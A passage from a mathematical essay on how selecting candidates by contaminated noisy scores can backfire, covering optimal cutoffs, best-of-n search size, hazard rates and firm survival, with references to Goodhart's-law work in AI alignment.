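| 50% | 3.25 | 2.35 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 1.90 | 1.67 | 3.8 |
| 1% | 1.47 | 1.40 | 5.8 |
| 0.1% | 1.31 | 1.28 | 7.9 |

Rarer contamination needs less extra width to produce a fall, but the fall then begins further from the average. At 1 per cent contamination and R just above 1.47, fewer than one candidate in 50 million scores high enough to reach it. With R = 1.1, the mixture weight has to be below about one in a billion, and the fall starts more than 21 standard deviations from the average, too far out for anyone to observe. A fall matters in practice only if the contaminant is several times as wide as the core or there is a good deal of contamination.

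For each R, the condition also gives the largest mixture weight at which the dip still occurs. In Neyman's example of 2,000 health trials, half of them noisy, R is 5, and the dip would persist until about 74 per cent of the trials were noisy. With k = 10 and τ = σ, it persists until more than 99 per cent of the measurements are contaminated.

Reducing contamination can introduce a fall in the curve. If true contributions in the district varied three times as much as the core noise, R would be 1.8, just short of the 1.90 that a fall requires at 10 per cent contamination. At 7 per cent, the curve would turn down. Expected true value would still be higher at every positive score than at 10 per cent. The curve would fall because it follows the steep clean line for longer, and so has further to drop once contamination dominates.

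### The curve turns when p is about 1/z²

When R is large, the right side of the peak equation is close to zero and 1 − 1/R is close to 1. What remains is p·z² = 1, so the curve turns when

p ≈ 1/z²

At z = 3 this is about 11 per cent, so expected true value starts to fall when roughly eight in nine candidates at that score still have clean measurements.

The rule comes from balancing two effects of a higher score. If contaminated scores are nearly worthless, m(s) is approximately b₀·s·(1 − p), the clean estimate multiplied by the probability that the score is clean. A score 1 per cent higher raises the clean estimate by 1 per cent, but it also raises the odds of contamination by about z² per cent, or 9 per cent at z = 3. If p is one ninth, the probability that the score is clean then falls from 88.9 to 88.0 per cent, a relative loss of 1 per cent that cancels the gain.

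A more exact version is

p = [R/((R − 1)·z²)] · [1 + 1/((R − 1)(1 − p))]

For k = 10 and ε = 1 per cent, the corrections raise p at the peak only from 10.9 to 11.4 per cent. The simple rule is poor when R is small, because contaminated scores then still carry some information about true value, so p must be higher before the estimate starts to fall. In the district, where R is 5, the rule gives 18 per cent and the true figure is 31 per cent. In Neyman's example, the rule gives 30 per cent, but the peak is at 63 per cent.

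People who screen for bad measurements often ask when a score is more likely to be contaminated than clean. If contamination is rare and much wider than the core, that point comes later than the peak, although in Neyman's example it comes earlier. Bogdan, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2010), in *Asymptotic Bayes-optimality under sparsity of some multiple testing procedures*, worked out the corresponding threshold for a mixture of two normal distributions with the same centre. One of their applications is the search for genes that influence a trait, where most genes have tiny effects and a few have large ones. A researcher who knows the parameters should assign an observation to the wide component when

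z² ≥ [R/(R − 1)] · [ln R + 2 ln((1 − ε)/ε) + 2 ln δ]

Here δ is the loss from wrongly flagging a narrow case divided by the loss from missing a wide one. With equal losses, δ = 1 and the threshold is the score at which p is exactly one half. For k = 10 and ε = 1 per cent, that score is 5.17, where expected true value has already dropped from 1.90 to 1.32. The threshold would coincide with the peak only if missing a contaminated score were about eight times as bad as flagging a clean one. The calculation of p is the same as in the genetic application, although the wide component contains the discoveries there and the errors here.

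Radio engineers face a similar choice when they blank large readings, replacing them with zero. Banelli's equation for the threshold that minimises mean squared error amounts to m(s) = s/2, so blanking should begin where the expected signal has dropped to half the reading. If the background noise is weak and the interference is rare and very strong, this threshold is again close to the point where p = ½, and therefore beyond the peak.

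### The square-root-of-log law

The rule p ≈ 1/z² also shows how far out the peak lies. For small ε and large R, the logarithm of the odds is approximately −ln(1/ε) − ½ ln R + ½z². Setting this equal to −ln z² gives

z² ≈ 2·[ln(1/ε) + ½ ln R − ln z²]

Since z² appears on both sides, we solve the equation by repeated substitution. For k = 10, ε = 1 per cent and a first guess of z² = 9, the right side is 8.74, and after a few more rounds the value settles at 8.79. This gives a peak at a score of 4.19, while the exact value is 4.29. As ε shrinks toward zero, the first term outgrows the others and z approaches √(2 ln(1/ε)).

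The table gives exact solutions of the peak equation for τ = σ = 1 and k = 10.

| Mixture weight | Peak score | Expected true value at the peak | Contamination probability at the peak | Score where p = ½ | Trough score | Expected true value at the trough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.32 | 1.35 | 19% | 4.12 | 6.73 | 0.070 |
| 1% | 4.29 | 1.90 | 11% | 5.17 | 7.49 | 0.077 |
| 0.1% | 5.12 | 2.36 | 8% | 6.02 | 8.13 | 0.083 |
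| 0.01% | 5.87 | 2.76 | 6% | 6.75 | 8.73 | 0.089 |

Making contamination a thousand times rarer moves the peak from 3.32 to 5.87 and roughly doubles its height. Each further tenfold reduction moves the peak less, because it adds a nearly constant amount to z² and therefore a shrinking amount to z. To double the peak score of 4.29, an organisation would have to reduce contamination from one case in a hundred to about three in a billion.

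The reason is the thin tail of the clean scores. A score of 6 is more than four standard deviations from the mean for a clean measurement but well under one for a contaminated measurement. The density of clean scores drops so steeply here that it soon falls below the density of contaminated scores, even when contaminated scores have a tiny weight. Reducing ε tenfold raises the score at which this happens by less than one point.

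Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found that small failure rates matter just as much when someone accumulates evidence for a hypothesis. If a long series of observations all agree, but there is some chance that the whole process has failed, certainty in the hypothesis can decrease as the evidence appears to get stronger. Even surprisingly low failure rates make high confidence very hard to reach. Their examples are archaeological finds, legal evidence and the tests cryptographers use to check whether a number is prime. They conclude that earlier analyses of some of these tests underestimated the false-negative rate by a factor of up to 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴.

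Because the peak moves slowly, an analyst who knows ε only to within a factor of ten still knows the peak score to within about one point. Underestimating ε does more harm than overestimating it, because the curve is steeper beyond the peak than before it. Suppose the true mixture weight is 1 per cent, which gives an expected true value of 1.90 at the peak. An analyst who believes the weight is 10 per cent will put the peak at 3.32, where the expected true value is 1.63. One who believes it is 0.1 per cent will put the peak at 5.12, where the expected true value is only 1.39.

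In practice, the later rise does not happen in this example. At 1 per cent contamination, the curve regains its peak height of 1.90 only near a score of 192, which is about 19 standard deviations from the mean even for contaminated scores.

### Wider contaminants and more precise measurements

A wider contaminant brings the peak closer only up to a point, as the next table shows for τ = σ = 1 and ε = 1 per cent. The last column gives the proportion of contaminated scores that lie further from the average than the peak score, in either direction.

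| k | Peak score | Expected true value at the peak | Expected true value at the trough | Contaminated scores beyond the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.10 | 2.18 | 1.57 | 2% |
| 3 | 4.37 | 1.89 | 0.73 | 17% |
| 5 | 4.18 | 1.83 | 0.28 | 41% |
| 10 | 4.29 | 1.90 | 0.077 | 67% |
| 30 | 4.64 | 2.11 | 0.010 | 88% |
| 100 | 5.06 | 2.33 | 0.001 | 96% |

The peak comes earliest when the contaminant is about five times as wide as the core. A contaminant only twice as wide is hard to distinguish from the core until scores are very high, and even a contaminated score remains fairly informative. A contaminant a hundred times as wide spreads its scores so widely that few fall between 4 and 5, so a score in that range is less likely to be contaminated. This effect is the factor R^(−1/2) in the odds, and it moves the peak outward as slowly as a smaller ε does. Extra width has a much larger effect after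 the peak, where expected true value drops almost to the prior mean and stays there over a longer range of scores.

The last column also shows why a narrow contaminant is easy to ignore. With k = 2, only one contaminated score in fifty lies beyond the peak, so the dip affects very few candidates. The same problem arises for Bogdan and colleagues as the wide component becomes rarer. Their threshold moves outward, and for a fixed R the share of wide cases beyond it shrinks towards zero. That share stays above zero only if R grows at least in proportion to ln(1/ε).

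Comparisons across mixture weights can mislead if the width changes at the same time. In Banelli's curves for Class A noise, large readings map to a nearly constant level when A, the average number of active interference sources, is 0.1, and to roughly zero when A is 0.001. The model holds the average interference power fixed, so when sources are a hundred times rarer, each adds a hundred times as much variance. The deeper drop at A = 0.001 is therefore largely due to the greater width. This agrees with the two tables above, where the height of the trough depends strongly on k and hardly at all on ε.

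More precise measurement also moves the peak. Suppose the noise of 1 comes from differences between pupils and the contaminated noise of 10 from faulty marking. Classes four times as large would cut σ to 0.5 but leave the contaminated noise at 10, so k would rise to 20. The peak would then move from 4.29 to 3.44, and its height would rise from 1.90 to 2.46. If larger classes somehow halved the contaminated noise too, the peak would be at 3.31 with a height of 2.33.

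In both cases the peak stays close to z = 3, and it moves mostly because the unit is smaller. Once ordinary luck can no longer produce a score of 4, a faulty measurement becomes a better explanation for it. A score of 4 is below the peak before the change and above it afterwards, although its expected true value rises slightly, from 1.87 to 1.98. A district that improves its tests should therefore lower the score at which it starts to worry about marking errors.

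### A Cauchy contaminant

With a different contaminant, the contaminated scores no longer follow a straight line. Let m₁(s) be the expected true value among contaminated scores only, and m₁′ its slope. The turning points then satisfy

(1 − p)·b₀ + p·m₁′ = p(1 − p)·(b₀s − m₁)²/τ²

This holds for any contaminant that is independent of the true value. The left side is the gain from a higher score at constant trust, and the right side is the loss from declining trust. Substituting m₁ = b₁·s recovers the peak equation.

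For a Cauchy contaminant, m₁ is close to 2τ²/s at high scores. Cook (2010), in *Asymptotic results for Normal-Cauchy model*, proves the 1/s rate for the equivalent problem of a normal measurement of a Cauchy quantity. Inserting m₁ ≈ 2τ²/s changes the rule of thumb to

p ≈ z²/(z² − 2)²

At z = 3 this gives 18 per cent instead of 11, and the two rules converge as z grows. The official can tolerate a higher probability of contamination because Cauchy noise also becomes rarer at higher scores, though far more slowly than clean noise. Each extra point therefore raises the odds of contamination a little less than it would with a very wide normal contaminant.

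The position of the peak follows from the Cauchy density, which is close to γ/(πs²) far out if γ is its scale:

z² ≈ 2 ln(1/ε) + 2 ln(√(τ² + σ²)/γ) + ln(π/2)

Again z grows as the square root of the logarithm of 1/ε. The term −ln z² from the normal case disappears because the factor 1/s² in the Cauchy density cancels it. With τ, σ and γ all equal to 1 and 1 per cent contamination, the exact peak is at a score of 4.74 (the formula gives 4.55) and has a height of 2.12. In Tukey's example, with one Cauchy draw in ten billion, the mixture weight is 100 million times smaller, but the peak moves only to 9.7, with a height of 4.8.

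Expected true value has a trough with a normal contaminant but not with a Cauchy contaminant. At 1 per cent contamination and a score of 7.5, it is about 0.29 with the Cauchy contaminant and 0.08 with the normal contaminant of k = 10. The two curves cross at a score of about 14, and the heavy-tailed Cauchy contaminant gives the lower value only above that score. Over the range of scores that a few hundred candidates usually produce, both contaminants lead to a peak between 4 and 5 followed by a steep fall, and the far tail has little effect on this pattern.

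### Why the order of the limits matters

At any fixed score, the odds of contamination go to 0 as ε does, so m(s) approaches b₀·s, the straight line that normal noise would give. This doesn't show that contamination of one in a million is negligible at every score.

With a Cauchy contaminant, however, it is equally correct that for any fixed ε, however small, expected true value returns to the prior mean as the score increases. Taking the two limits in different orders gives opposite answers:

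- ε → 0 first, then s → ∞: expected true value grows without limit.
- s → ∞ first, then ε → 0: expected true value is 0.

A smaller ε moves the peak to a higher score and makes it taller, but the curve always falls after the peak. No positive ε, however small, keeps the curve close to the straight line at all scores.

The square-root-of-log law determines which answer applies to a given mixture weight and score. Suppose the mixture weight ε shrinks while the score of interest grows as z = a·√(2 ln(1/ε)) for some constant a. Apart from slowly varying factors, the odds of contamination are then ε^(1 − a²). If a is below 1, the odds go to 0 and expected true value follows the clean line. If a is above 1, the odds grow without limit and expected true value goes to 0. For a mixture weight of one in a million, the boundary at a = 1 is z = 5.3. A claim that contamination is negligible should therefore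 state the highest score it covers.

The same conflict is milder with a normal contaminant, because the curve eventually rises again. The order of the limits determines its slope, since the ratio m(s)/s tends to b₀ if ε goes to 0 first and to b₁ if the score goes to infinity first. With k = 10 and τ = σ = 1, b₀ is 1/2 and b₁ is 1/101.

The width of a normal contaminant raises the same problem. At a fixed score and a fixed ε, widening the contaminant moves the expected true value back towards the straight line for clean noise, because fewer contaminated scores fall near that score. With τ = σ = 1 and ε = 1 per cent, the expected true value at a score of 5 is 1.53 for k = 10, 2.33 for k = 100 and 2.48 for k = 1,000, compared with 2.5 for clean noise. Yet for each of these widths the curve falls steeply not far beyond its peak, and it comes closer to 0 when the contaminant is wider.

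## Selecting by cutoff or by best of n

The curve m(s) gives the expected true value of candidates who score exactly s, but selection usually lets in a range of scores. A district may pay a bonus to every teacher whose class scores at least 5 points above average, or promote the highest-scoring teacher out of fifty. In both cases, the winners' average true value is an average of m(s) over the winning scores, including scores beyond the peak.

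### The cutoff curve is a hazard rate

The cutoff curve T(t) is the average true value of all candidates who score at least t:

T(t) = ∫ₜ^∞ m(s) f(s) ds / P(S ≥ t)

When true values are normal, the log-density formula turns the product m(s)·f(s) into −τ²·f′(s). The integral of −f′ from t upwards is f(t), because the density vanishes at very high scores. Therefore

T(t) = τ² · f(t)/P(S ≥ t)

The fraction on the right is the hazard rate of the score, which reliability engineers also call the failure rate. If S were the age at which a machine part breaks, the hazard rate at t would be the rate at which parts still working at age t break. The formula holds for any noise independent of the true value, so an analyst who knows τ can calculate T(t) from the distribution of the scores alone.

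With purely normal noise and z = t/√(τ² + σ²), the formula becomes

T(t) = [τ²/√(τ² + σ²)] · φ(z)/(1 − Φ(z))

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. Economists call the last fraction the inverse Mills ratio, and Lu and Smits (2026), in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, use it in the same way. It rises for ever, so with normal noise a stricter cutoff always selects better candidates on average.

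Mixing can change that. Block, Li and Savits (2005) note in *Mixtures of normal distributions* that a mixture of normals with equal widths still has a rising failure rate if the centres are close together. In a contaminated score distribution, the centres coincide but the widths differ, and the failure rate can fall. Engineers see this effect in batches that combine fragile and sturdy parts. The fragile parts break early, so the remaining parts break less often. Clean scores are like the fragile parts because they run out quickly as the cutoff rises, and most of the remaining candidates are contaminated. The shape of the failure rate can also depend on the proportions of the mixture, which Block, Langberg and Savits (2012) set out to explain for failure rates in general in *A Glaser Twist*.

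### Where to set the cutoff

Differentiating T(t) gives

T′(t) = [f(t)/P(S ≥ t)] · [T(t) − m(t)]

Raising the cutoff t slightly removes the candidates who score exactly t. This raises the selected group's average true value, T, if those candidates' expected true value m(t) is below T, and lowers it if m(t) is above T. T therefore peaks where m crosses it from below. Since m is still rising at that crossing, the best cutoff comes before the peak of m.

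The table gives the best cutoffs for τ = σ = 1 and k = 10.

| Mixture weight | Best cutoff | Peak of m(s) | Average true value above the best cutoff | Share of candidates kept | Contaminated share of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 3.3 | 0.87 | 13% | 32% |
| 1% | 2.9 | 4.3 | 1.45 | 2.3% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 3.9 | 5.1 | 1.94 | 0.32% | 11% |
| 0.01% | 4.8 | 5.9 | 2.37 | 0.041% | 8% |

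Using the peak of m as a cutoff is a serious mistake. At 1 per cent contamination, candidates who score exactly 4.29 have an expected true value of 1.90, but those who score 4.29 or more average only 0.70, and 74 per cent of them are contaminated. Raising the cutoff to about 6.5 lowers the average to 0.13, whereas keeping the upper half of all candidates would give 0.56.

A milder contaminant causes smaller losses. In the district with 10 per cent contamination, k = 3 and τ = σ = 2 points, the best cutoff is 5.1 points above average. It keeps about one teacher in 18, with an average contribution of 2.2 points. At stricter cutoffs, the average never falls below 1.4 points. In Neyman's example of 2,000 health trials, half of them noisy, the choice of cutoff hardly matters. Average quality is 0.61 above a cutoff of 2 and never drops below 0.58 at stricter ones, because the interventions with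 the very highest scores partly make up for those in the dip. T can fall only if m falls, but with 73 per cent of the trials noisy, the dip in m(s) would be too shallow to make T(t) fall, and T(t) would rise at every cutoff.

Many institutions have a fixed number of places and set the cutoff to fill them. The next table shows the average true value of the selected candidates in that case, again for τ = σ = 1 and k = 10.

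| Share kept | No contamination | ε = 0.1% | ε = 1% | ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.20 | 0.85 |
| Top 1% | 1.88 | 1.83 | 1.30 | 0.17 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.38 | 1.69 | 0.17 | 0.27 |

Contamination does little harm while the share of candidates kept is much larger than the mixture weight. With a contaminant this wide, between 30 and 40 per cent of contaminated candidates score above any cutoff from 3 to 5. At ε = 1 per cent, those high scorers are about a third of a per cent of all candidates, which is a small part of the top 10 per cent but more than enough to fill the top 0.1 per cent. The last entry in the bottom row is higher than its neighbour because the average has started to climb again along the contaminated line.

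Lu and Smits prove that when a fixed share of candidates is selected, shrinking every error by the same factor never lowers the average true value of the selected group. With a fixed cutoff, shrinking the errors can lower that average, because the number of people selected changes too. If the noise is normal and independent, this happens only when more than about 80 per cent of candidates would pass on their true values alone.

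Economists who study screening have found similar reversals. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives an example, following Lagziel and Lehrer, of a journal editor who relies on noisy referee reports. The average quality of the papers she publishes rises from close to a B+ to an A− when she accepts the top-rated 13 per cent instead of only the top 5 per cent. Heinsalu's *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity imply a bias of screening* (2019) shows that a looser cutoff can improve the whole distribution of quality as well as the average, so that accepted papers are more likely to meet any given standard.

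In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) offer a rule of thumb for the smallest share worth selecting. They study a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. As selection gets stricter, the average goal value of the selected items levels off if the noise is exponential, but rises and then drops sharply if the noise follows a power law. From the power-law case, they conclude that keeping a share smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal. Under this rule, a correlation of 0.9 would mean keeping at least roughly the top half, and keeping only the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995.

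This rule doesn't carry over to contaminated normal noise. At ε = 1 per cent and k = 10, the correlation is 0.58 and the formula gives a share of 141 per cent, which would rule out selection. The best cutoff, however, keeps 2.3 per cent. The correlation reflects the total variance of the noise, so it can be the same whether every score has a little noise or a few scores have a lot.

### How many candidates to search

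Best of n means drawing n candidates and keeping the one with the highest score. The winning score rises with n, so a larger n acts like a stricter cutoff.

A simple approximation shows when to stop. Suppose the contaminant is so wide that a contaminated score is always far above or far below every clean one, with equal probability. A candidate with a large negative error is out of the running. One with a large positive error wins, and its expected true value is close to 0. The search therefore succeeds only if none of the n candidates has a large positive error, which has probability (1 − ε/2)ⁿ. In that case the winner is the best of about n clean candidates. Its score is roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above average, and its expected true value is proportional to that. The quantity to maximise is

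(1 − ε/2)ⁿ · √(2 ln n)

Taking logarithms and setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives

ln(1 − ε/2) + 1/(2n ln n) = 0

For small ε the first term is close to −ε/2, so

n · ln n ≈ 1/ε

The rule gives about 30 candidates for ε = 1 per cent, 190 for 0.1 per cent and 1,400 for 0.01 per cent. At the best n, the chance that the top-scoring candidate has a large error is about 1/(2 ln n), or 14 per cent with 30 candidates and 7 per cent with 1,400.

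For normal true values there is also an exact expression. If F is the cumulative distribution of the scores, the expected true value of the winner is

τ² · n(n − 1) · ∫ f(s)² F(s)ⁿ⁻² ds

Evaluating it numerically for τ = σ = 1 and k = 10 gives the following results.

| Mixture weight | Best n by the rule | Best n, exact | Expected true value at the exact best n | Share kept by the best cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
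| 1% | 30 | 53 | 1.34 | 1 in 44 |
| 0.1% | 190 | about 350 | 1.85 | 1 in 310 |
| 0.01% | 1,400 | about 2,700 | 2.30 | 1 in 2,450 |

The rule's results are too low by a factor of almost two, for two reasons. First, √(2 ln n) overstates the average maximum of n standard normal draws. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) uses the same expression as an upper bound on the average amount by which the winner's score exceeds its true value, for noise with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. With 30 draws, the expression gives 2.61, while the true average is 2.04. The true average also grows proportionally faster with n, so a longer search is worthwhile. Correcting this alone raises the three results to about 38, 230 and 1,600.

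The rest of the gap comes from the width. With k = 10, a contaminated candidate beats the best clean one only about a third of the time, not half the time as in the rule. The rule also depends on the direction of large errors. If they always inflated the score, ε/2 would become ε, and the rule would change to n·ln n ≈ 1/(2ε).

Stopping too early lowers the expected true value less than stopping too late. At ε = 1 per cent, the expected true value peaks at 1.34 with 53 candidates. It is 1.30 with 30 candidates, 1.27 with 100, 1.03 with 200 and 0.24 with 1,000. Without contamination, the best of 1,000 would average 2.29. Because the contaminant is normal, the expected true value would eventually rise again in a longer search, but regaining 1.34 would take more than 10⁴⁰ candidates.

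Rarer contamination moves the peak of m(s) only a little, as the square-root-of-log law showed, but it greatly increases the best number of candidates. Cutting the contamination rate from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent moves the peak from 4.29 to 5.87 and raises the best number of candidates from 53 to about 2,700, because raising the highest clean score even from 4 to 5 takes many times more candidates. With this fiftyfold increase in candidates, the winner's expected true value rises only modestly, from 1.34 to 2.30.

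*Extensions of stability selection using subsamples of observations and covariates* (2014) finds the same turning point when an analyst tries to choose the most informative of many variables. Each variable's observed score is its true score plus noise, and the analyst picks the variable with the highest observed score. In simulations with Cauchy or Student's t noise, the probability of picking an uninformative variable fell to a minimum and then rose as the number of variables grew. The paper concludes that an analyst with too many variables does better to choose from random subsets of the best size.

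In the example with 1 per cent contamination, someone with 1,000 candidates could raise the winner's expected true value from 0.24 to 1.34 by discarding all but 53 at random. She could raise it further, to nearly 1.90, by keeping all 1,000 and choosing the one whose score is closest to the peak of m(s), but she would have to know roughly where the peak is.

### When selection gains nothing in the limit

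With a heavy-tailed contaminant, T(t) returns to the prior mean as the cutoff rises, and this doesn't depend on normal true values. Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas set out the result in 2023 in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, and Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, restate it as a theorem with these conditions:

- V and X are independent, and V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential: if X₁ and X₂ are independent draws of the noise, P(X₁ + X₂ > x)/P(X > x) tends to 2 as x grows.
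- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X: for some p > 1, tᵖ · P(V > t)/P(X > t) tends to 0.

Under these conditions, E[V | V + X ≥ t] tends to E[V] as t grows, so candidates who pass an extreme cutoff are on average no better than candidates picked at random.

Under the subexponential condition, when the sum of two errors is very large, almost always just one of them is large. Either error can be the large one, which is why the limit is 2.

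The proof compares the true values of the selected candidates with those of all candidates. A candidate with true value v passes the cutoff if its noise exceeds t − v. Relative to a candidate with a true value of 0, its chance of passing is

Q(v) = P(X > t − v)/P(X > t)

If Q were 1 for every v, selection would leave the distribution of true values unchanged. The proof takes a distance h(t) that grows slowly with t and splits the possible true values into four ranges:

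- Below −h(t), true values are rare to begin with, and selection makes them rarer.
- Between −h(t) and h(t), where almost all candidates lie, the tail of the noise is so flat that Q is close to 1.
- Between h(t) and t − h(t), the true value and the noise both have to be fairly large. The subexponential condition makes this combination too rare to matter.
- Above t − h(t), the true value reaches the cutoff almost by itself. Such candidates are rare because V has the lighter tail, but each adds about t to the total. The tail of V must therefore be lighter by more than a factor of t, which is why p has to exceed 1.

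Only the second range matters in the limit, and selection has no effect there.

The same independence also means that no cutoff t can push the average true value below the prior mean. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the technical appendix to the 2023 essay, gives a short argument for this. For any fixed noise value x, passing requires a true value of at least t − x, and such a minimum cannot lower the average.

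In contaminated noise, a small share ε of the draws comes from a heavy-tailed contaminant and the rest from a normal core. Both tail conditions concern limits of ratios, so they are unaffected when mixing scales the contaminant's tail by a constant factor. If the contaminant meets the conditions, the mixture therefore does too for every ε above zero, and the gain eventually disappears as the cutoff rises. The size of ε determines only how strict the cutoff must be before that happens.

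When true values are normal, the hazard-rate formula gives the rate of decline. If the probability of noise above x falls like x^(−α), the hazard rate at high cutoffs t is about α/t, so the average true value above the cutoff is T(t) ≈ τ²α/t. With a Cauchy contaminant and τ = σ = 1, this average is about 0.05 at a cutoff of 20, whether one candidate in a hundred is contaminated or one in ten billion.

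This makes the problem hard to rule out by testing. *Whether or Where?* (2026) compares best-of-n selection under two noise distributions, one of them normal, when the true value has a maximum. The results can be almost identical for every n up to some limit K. As n grows beyond K, the winner's true value approaches the maximum under normal noise but returns to the mean under the other distribution, which removes the entire benefit of selection. An organisation that has seen steady gains from best of n with up to 100 candidates has learned little about contamination at a rate of one in 10,000, which could ruin a search among 100,000.

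Tukey's contaminated normal doesn't meet the conditions, because its tail is normal and so not subexponential. Instead, it meets the condition Kwa and colleagues give for unlimited growth, which is that P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) tends to 0. For k = 10, τ = σ = 1 and 1 per cent contamination, T(t) climbs back to its earlier maximum of 1.45 only at a cutoff of about 146. That cutoff is more than 14 standard deviations above the mean even for contaminated scores, so no realistic search would reach it.

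### Survivors of repeated selection

Selection can also become stricter over time, as when the weakest firms leave an industry each year. *When More Selection Is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) shows that the average skill of the survivors can rise and then fall.

Their basic simulation has 50 firms. Each has a skill of 1 or 0 with equal probability, and its performance is its skill plus a noise term that stays fixed for the firm's lifetime. In every period, new firms replace the 10 per cent with the lowest performance. With normal noise, the proportion of skilled firms rises over time. With Cauchy noise, it rises at first, then falls back close to the original 50 per cent. In the Cauchy case, a firm that has survived 20 periods is a better choice to imitate than one that has survived 100.

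The explanation again depends on a hazard rate, this time of the noise. Suppose the threshold for survival has reached c. A firm at the threshold has noise of c if it is unskilled and c − 1 if it is skilled. When the threshold rises slightly, unskilled firms drop out at a rate equal to the noise's hazard rate at c, and skilled firms at a rate equal to its hazard rate at c − 1. If the hazard rate is rising, unskilled firms drop out faster. If it is falling, as it eventually is for the Cauchy and log-normal distributions, skilled firms drop out faster. By then the remaining unskilled firms have had enormous luck and are well above the threshold, while many skilled firms have survived with only moderate luck and are just above it.

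Denrell and colleagues also prove that the proportion of skilled firms returns to 50 per cent exactly when the noise is long-tailed, meaning that P(X > c + y)/P(X > c) tends to 1 for every fixed y > 0. This condition is weaker than Kwa and Thomas's. It is sufficient here because skill can only be 0 or 1, so no firm can reach a high threshold by skill.

For continuous skill, they rely on simulations. With normal skill and Cauchy noise, average skill again rises and then falls, but they could not derive a general condition for the decline. For normal skill and constant noise, the hazard-rate formula gives one. If nobody replaces the firms that leave, the survivors are those whose performance is above the current threshold. Their average skill is therefore T(t), which falls exactly where the hazard rate of performance falls.

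All of this happens only if a firm's luck persists. When noise is constant, surviving a hundred rounds of selection shows only that a firm's one initial draw was high enough to pass the last round. If firms instead draw new noise in each period, surviving a hundred rounds means passing a hundred separate tests. The last test may do very little to separate skilled from unskilled firms because its threshold is so high, but the early tests had moderate thresholds and did separate them. Denrell and colleagues prove that the proportion of skilled firms then rises in every period for any continuous noise distribution, including the Cauchy.

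The proportion of skilled firms can decline even when performance persists only partly. In one set of simulations, a share b of each period's performance carries over to the next, new Cauchy noise is added, and the weakest 35 per cent of firms leave each period. With b = 0.9 the proportion of skilled firms eventually declines, while with b = 0.8 it levels off. The decline also requires the survival threshold to keep rising, as it does when firms have to outperform each other. If every firm above a fixed standard survives, the proportion of skilled firms never falls.

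A district that retests its top scorers every year can expose only errors that don't recur. If a marking machine misreads one teacher's class code every time, further rounds won't expose the error, because it works like constant noise. But if the wrong answer key was a single accident, a second test draws new noise and exposes most such errors. *Dynamic screening* (2022) proves that a process with many stages can approach perfect screening even if no stage is more accurate than the one before, although adding just one stage can make the outcome worse.

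## What the result assumes

The shape of the expected-value curve depends on four assumptions: true values have thinner tails than the contaminant, the noise is independent of the true value, nobody can tell which scores are contaminated, and selection picks among existing candidates without changing them. Each assumption fails in some settings, and each failure changes the curve differently.

### When true values have the heavier tail

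Neyman assumed that the quality of health interventions is normally distributed. A critic of his example objected that the best interventions are orders of magnitude better than the average one. Trial noise, however, should be approximately normal by the central limit theorem, because trials average over many independent participants. The noise also shrinks as trials get larger. If the best intervention is 10 standard deviations above the mean, normal noise will hardly change anyone's estimate of it.

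Neyman replied that the theorem gives the shape of the noise but not its width. His log-normal distribution described uncertainty about that width, which readers have to guess. He added that the width might well grow in proportion to the effect under study, in which case heavy-tailed quality would produce heavy-tailed noise. The critic answered that noise varies far less between trials than quality does between interventions. Neyman agreed that one can estimate the standard error well for a clean experiment on a representative sample, but he thought conditions were rarely that clean in practice.

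The two were partly talking about different errors. The central limit theorem covers chance variation in which participants enter a trial and how they respond, but not a mistake that affects all of them, like the wrong answer key in the district. The outcome therefore depends on how common exceptional interventions are compared with serious mistakes.

Suppose that τ = σ = 1 and 1 per cent of measurements have contaminated noise with a standard deviation of 10. Now let a few candidates come from an exceptional group whose true values have a standard deviation of 20. The table gives the expected true value.

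| Score | No exceptional candidates | One in 1,000 | One in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.87 | 1.88 | 1.94 |
| 6 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 2.28 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 4.27 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 3.8 | 13.8 |
| 30 | 0.30 | 17.6 | 27.9 |

With one exceptional candidate in 1,000, expected true value still peaks at 1.92, drops to 0.47 near a score of 6.8 and doesn't return to 1.92 until a score near 16. With one in 100, it is almost flat around a score of 5 but never falls. In that case, a measurement at a score of 10 is still more likely to be contaminated than clean, but the expected true value is above 4 because the candidates who really are that good raise the average.

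Power-law tails show where the boundary lies. Let the probability of a true value above x fall as x^(−a), and that of contaminated noise above x as x^(−b). At a very high score, almost certainly just one of the two is large, and the odds that it is the true value are proportional to s^(b − a)/ε. There are four cases:

- If a is less than b, nearly all of a high score is true value, so m(s)/s tends to 1.
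- If a equals b, m(s)/s tends to a constant. When the two tails also have the same scale, this constant is 1/(1 + ε), so 1 per cent contamination takes only about 1 per cent off the score.
- If a is between b and b + 1, nearly every top score is contaminated, but m(s) still grows without limit. The exceptions are rare but so large that they raise the average.
- If a is greater than b + 1, expected true value returns to the prior mean.

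*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* covers the case where true value has the heavier tail by swapping V and X in its theorem, so selection yields no noise in the limit. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a paper on the limits of optimisation in AI, also reports that selection remains useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the error. The critic is therefore right that heavy-tailed quality can prevent the lasting decline. But expected true value still dips temporarily if exceptional candidates are rare enough compared with contaminated measurements, as in the one-in-1,000 case.

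### When the noise depends on the true value

In a review of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Vanessa Kosoy argued that the independence assumption is implausible for most applications. People choose a proxy because it works in familiar circumstances, she wrote, but elsewhere it may be unrelated or even opposed to the goal. Smiles on human-looking faces ordinarily indicate happy people, but not in a world with far more lifeless replicas than humans. Similarly, an expert's opinion of a research proposal is usually informative unless the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation.

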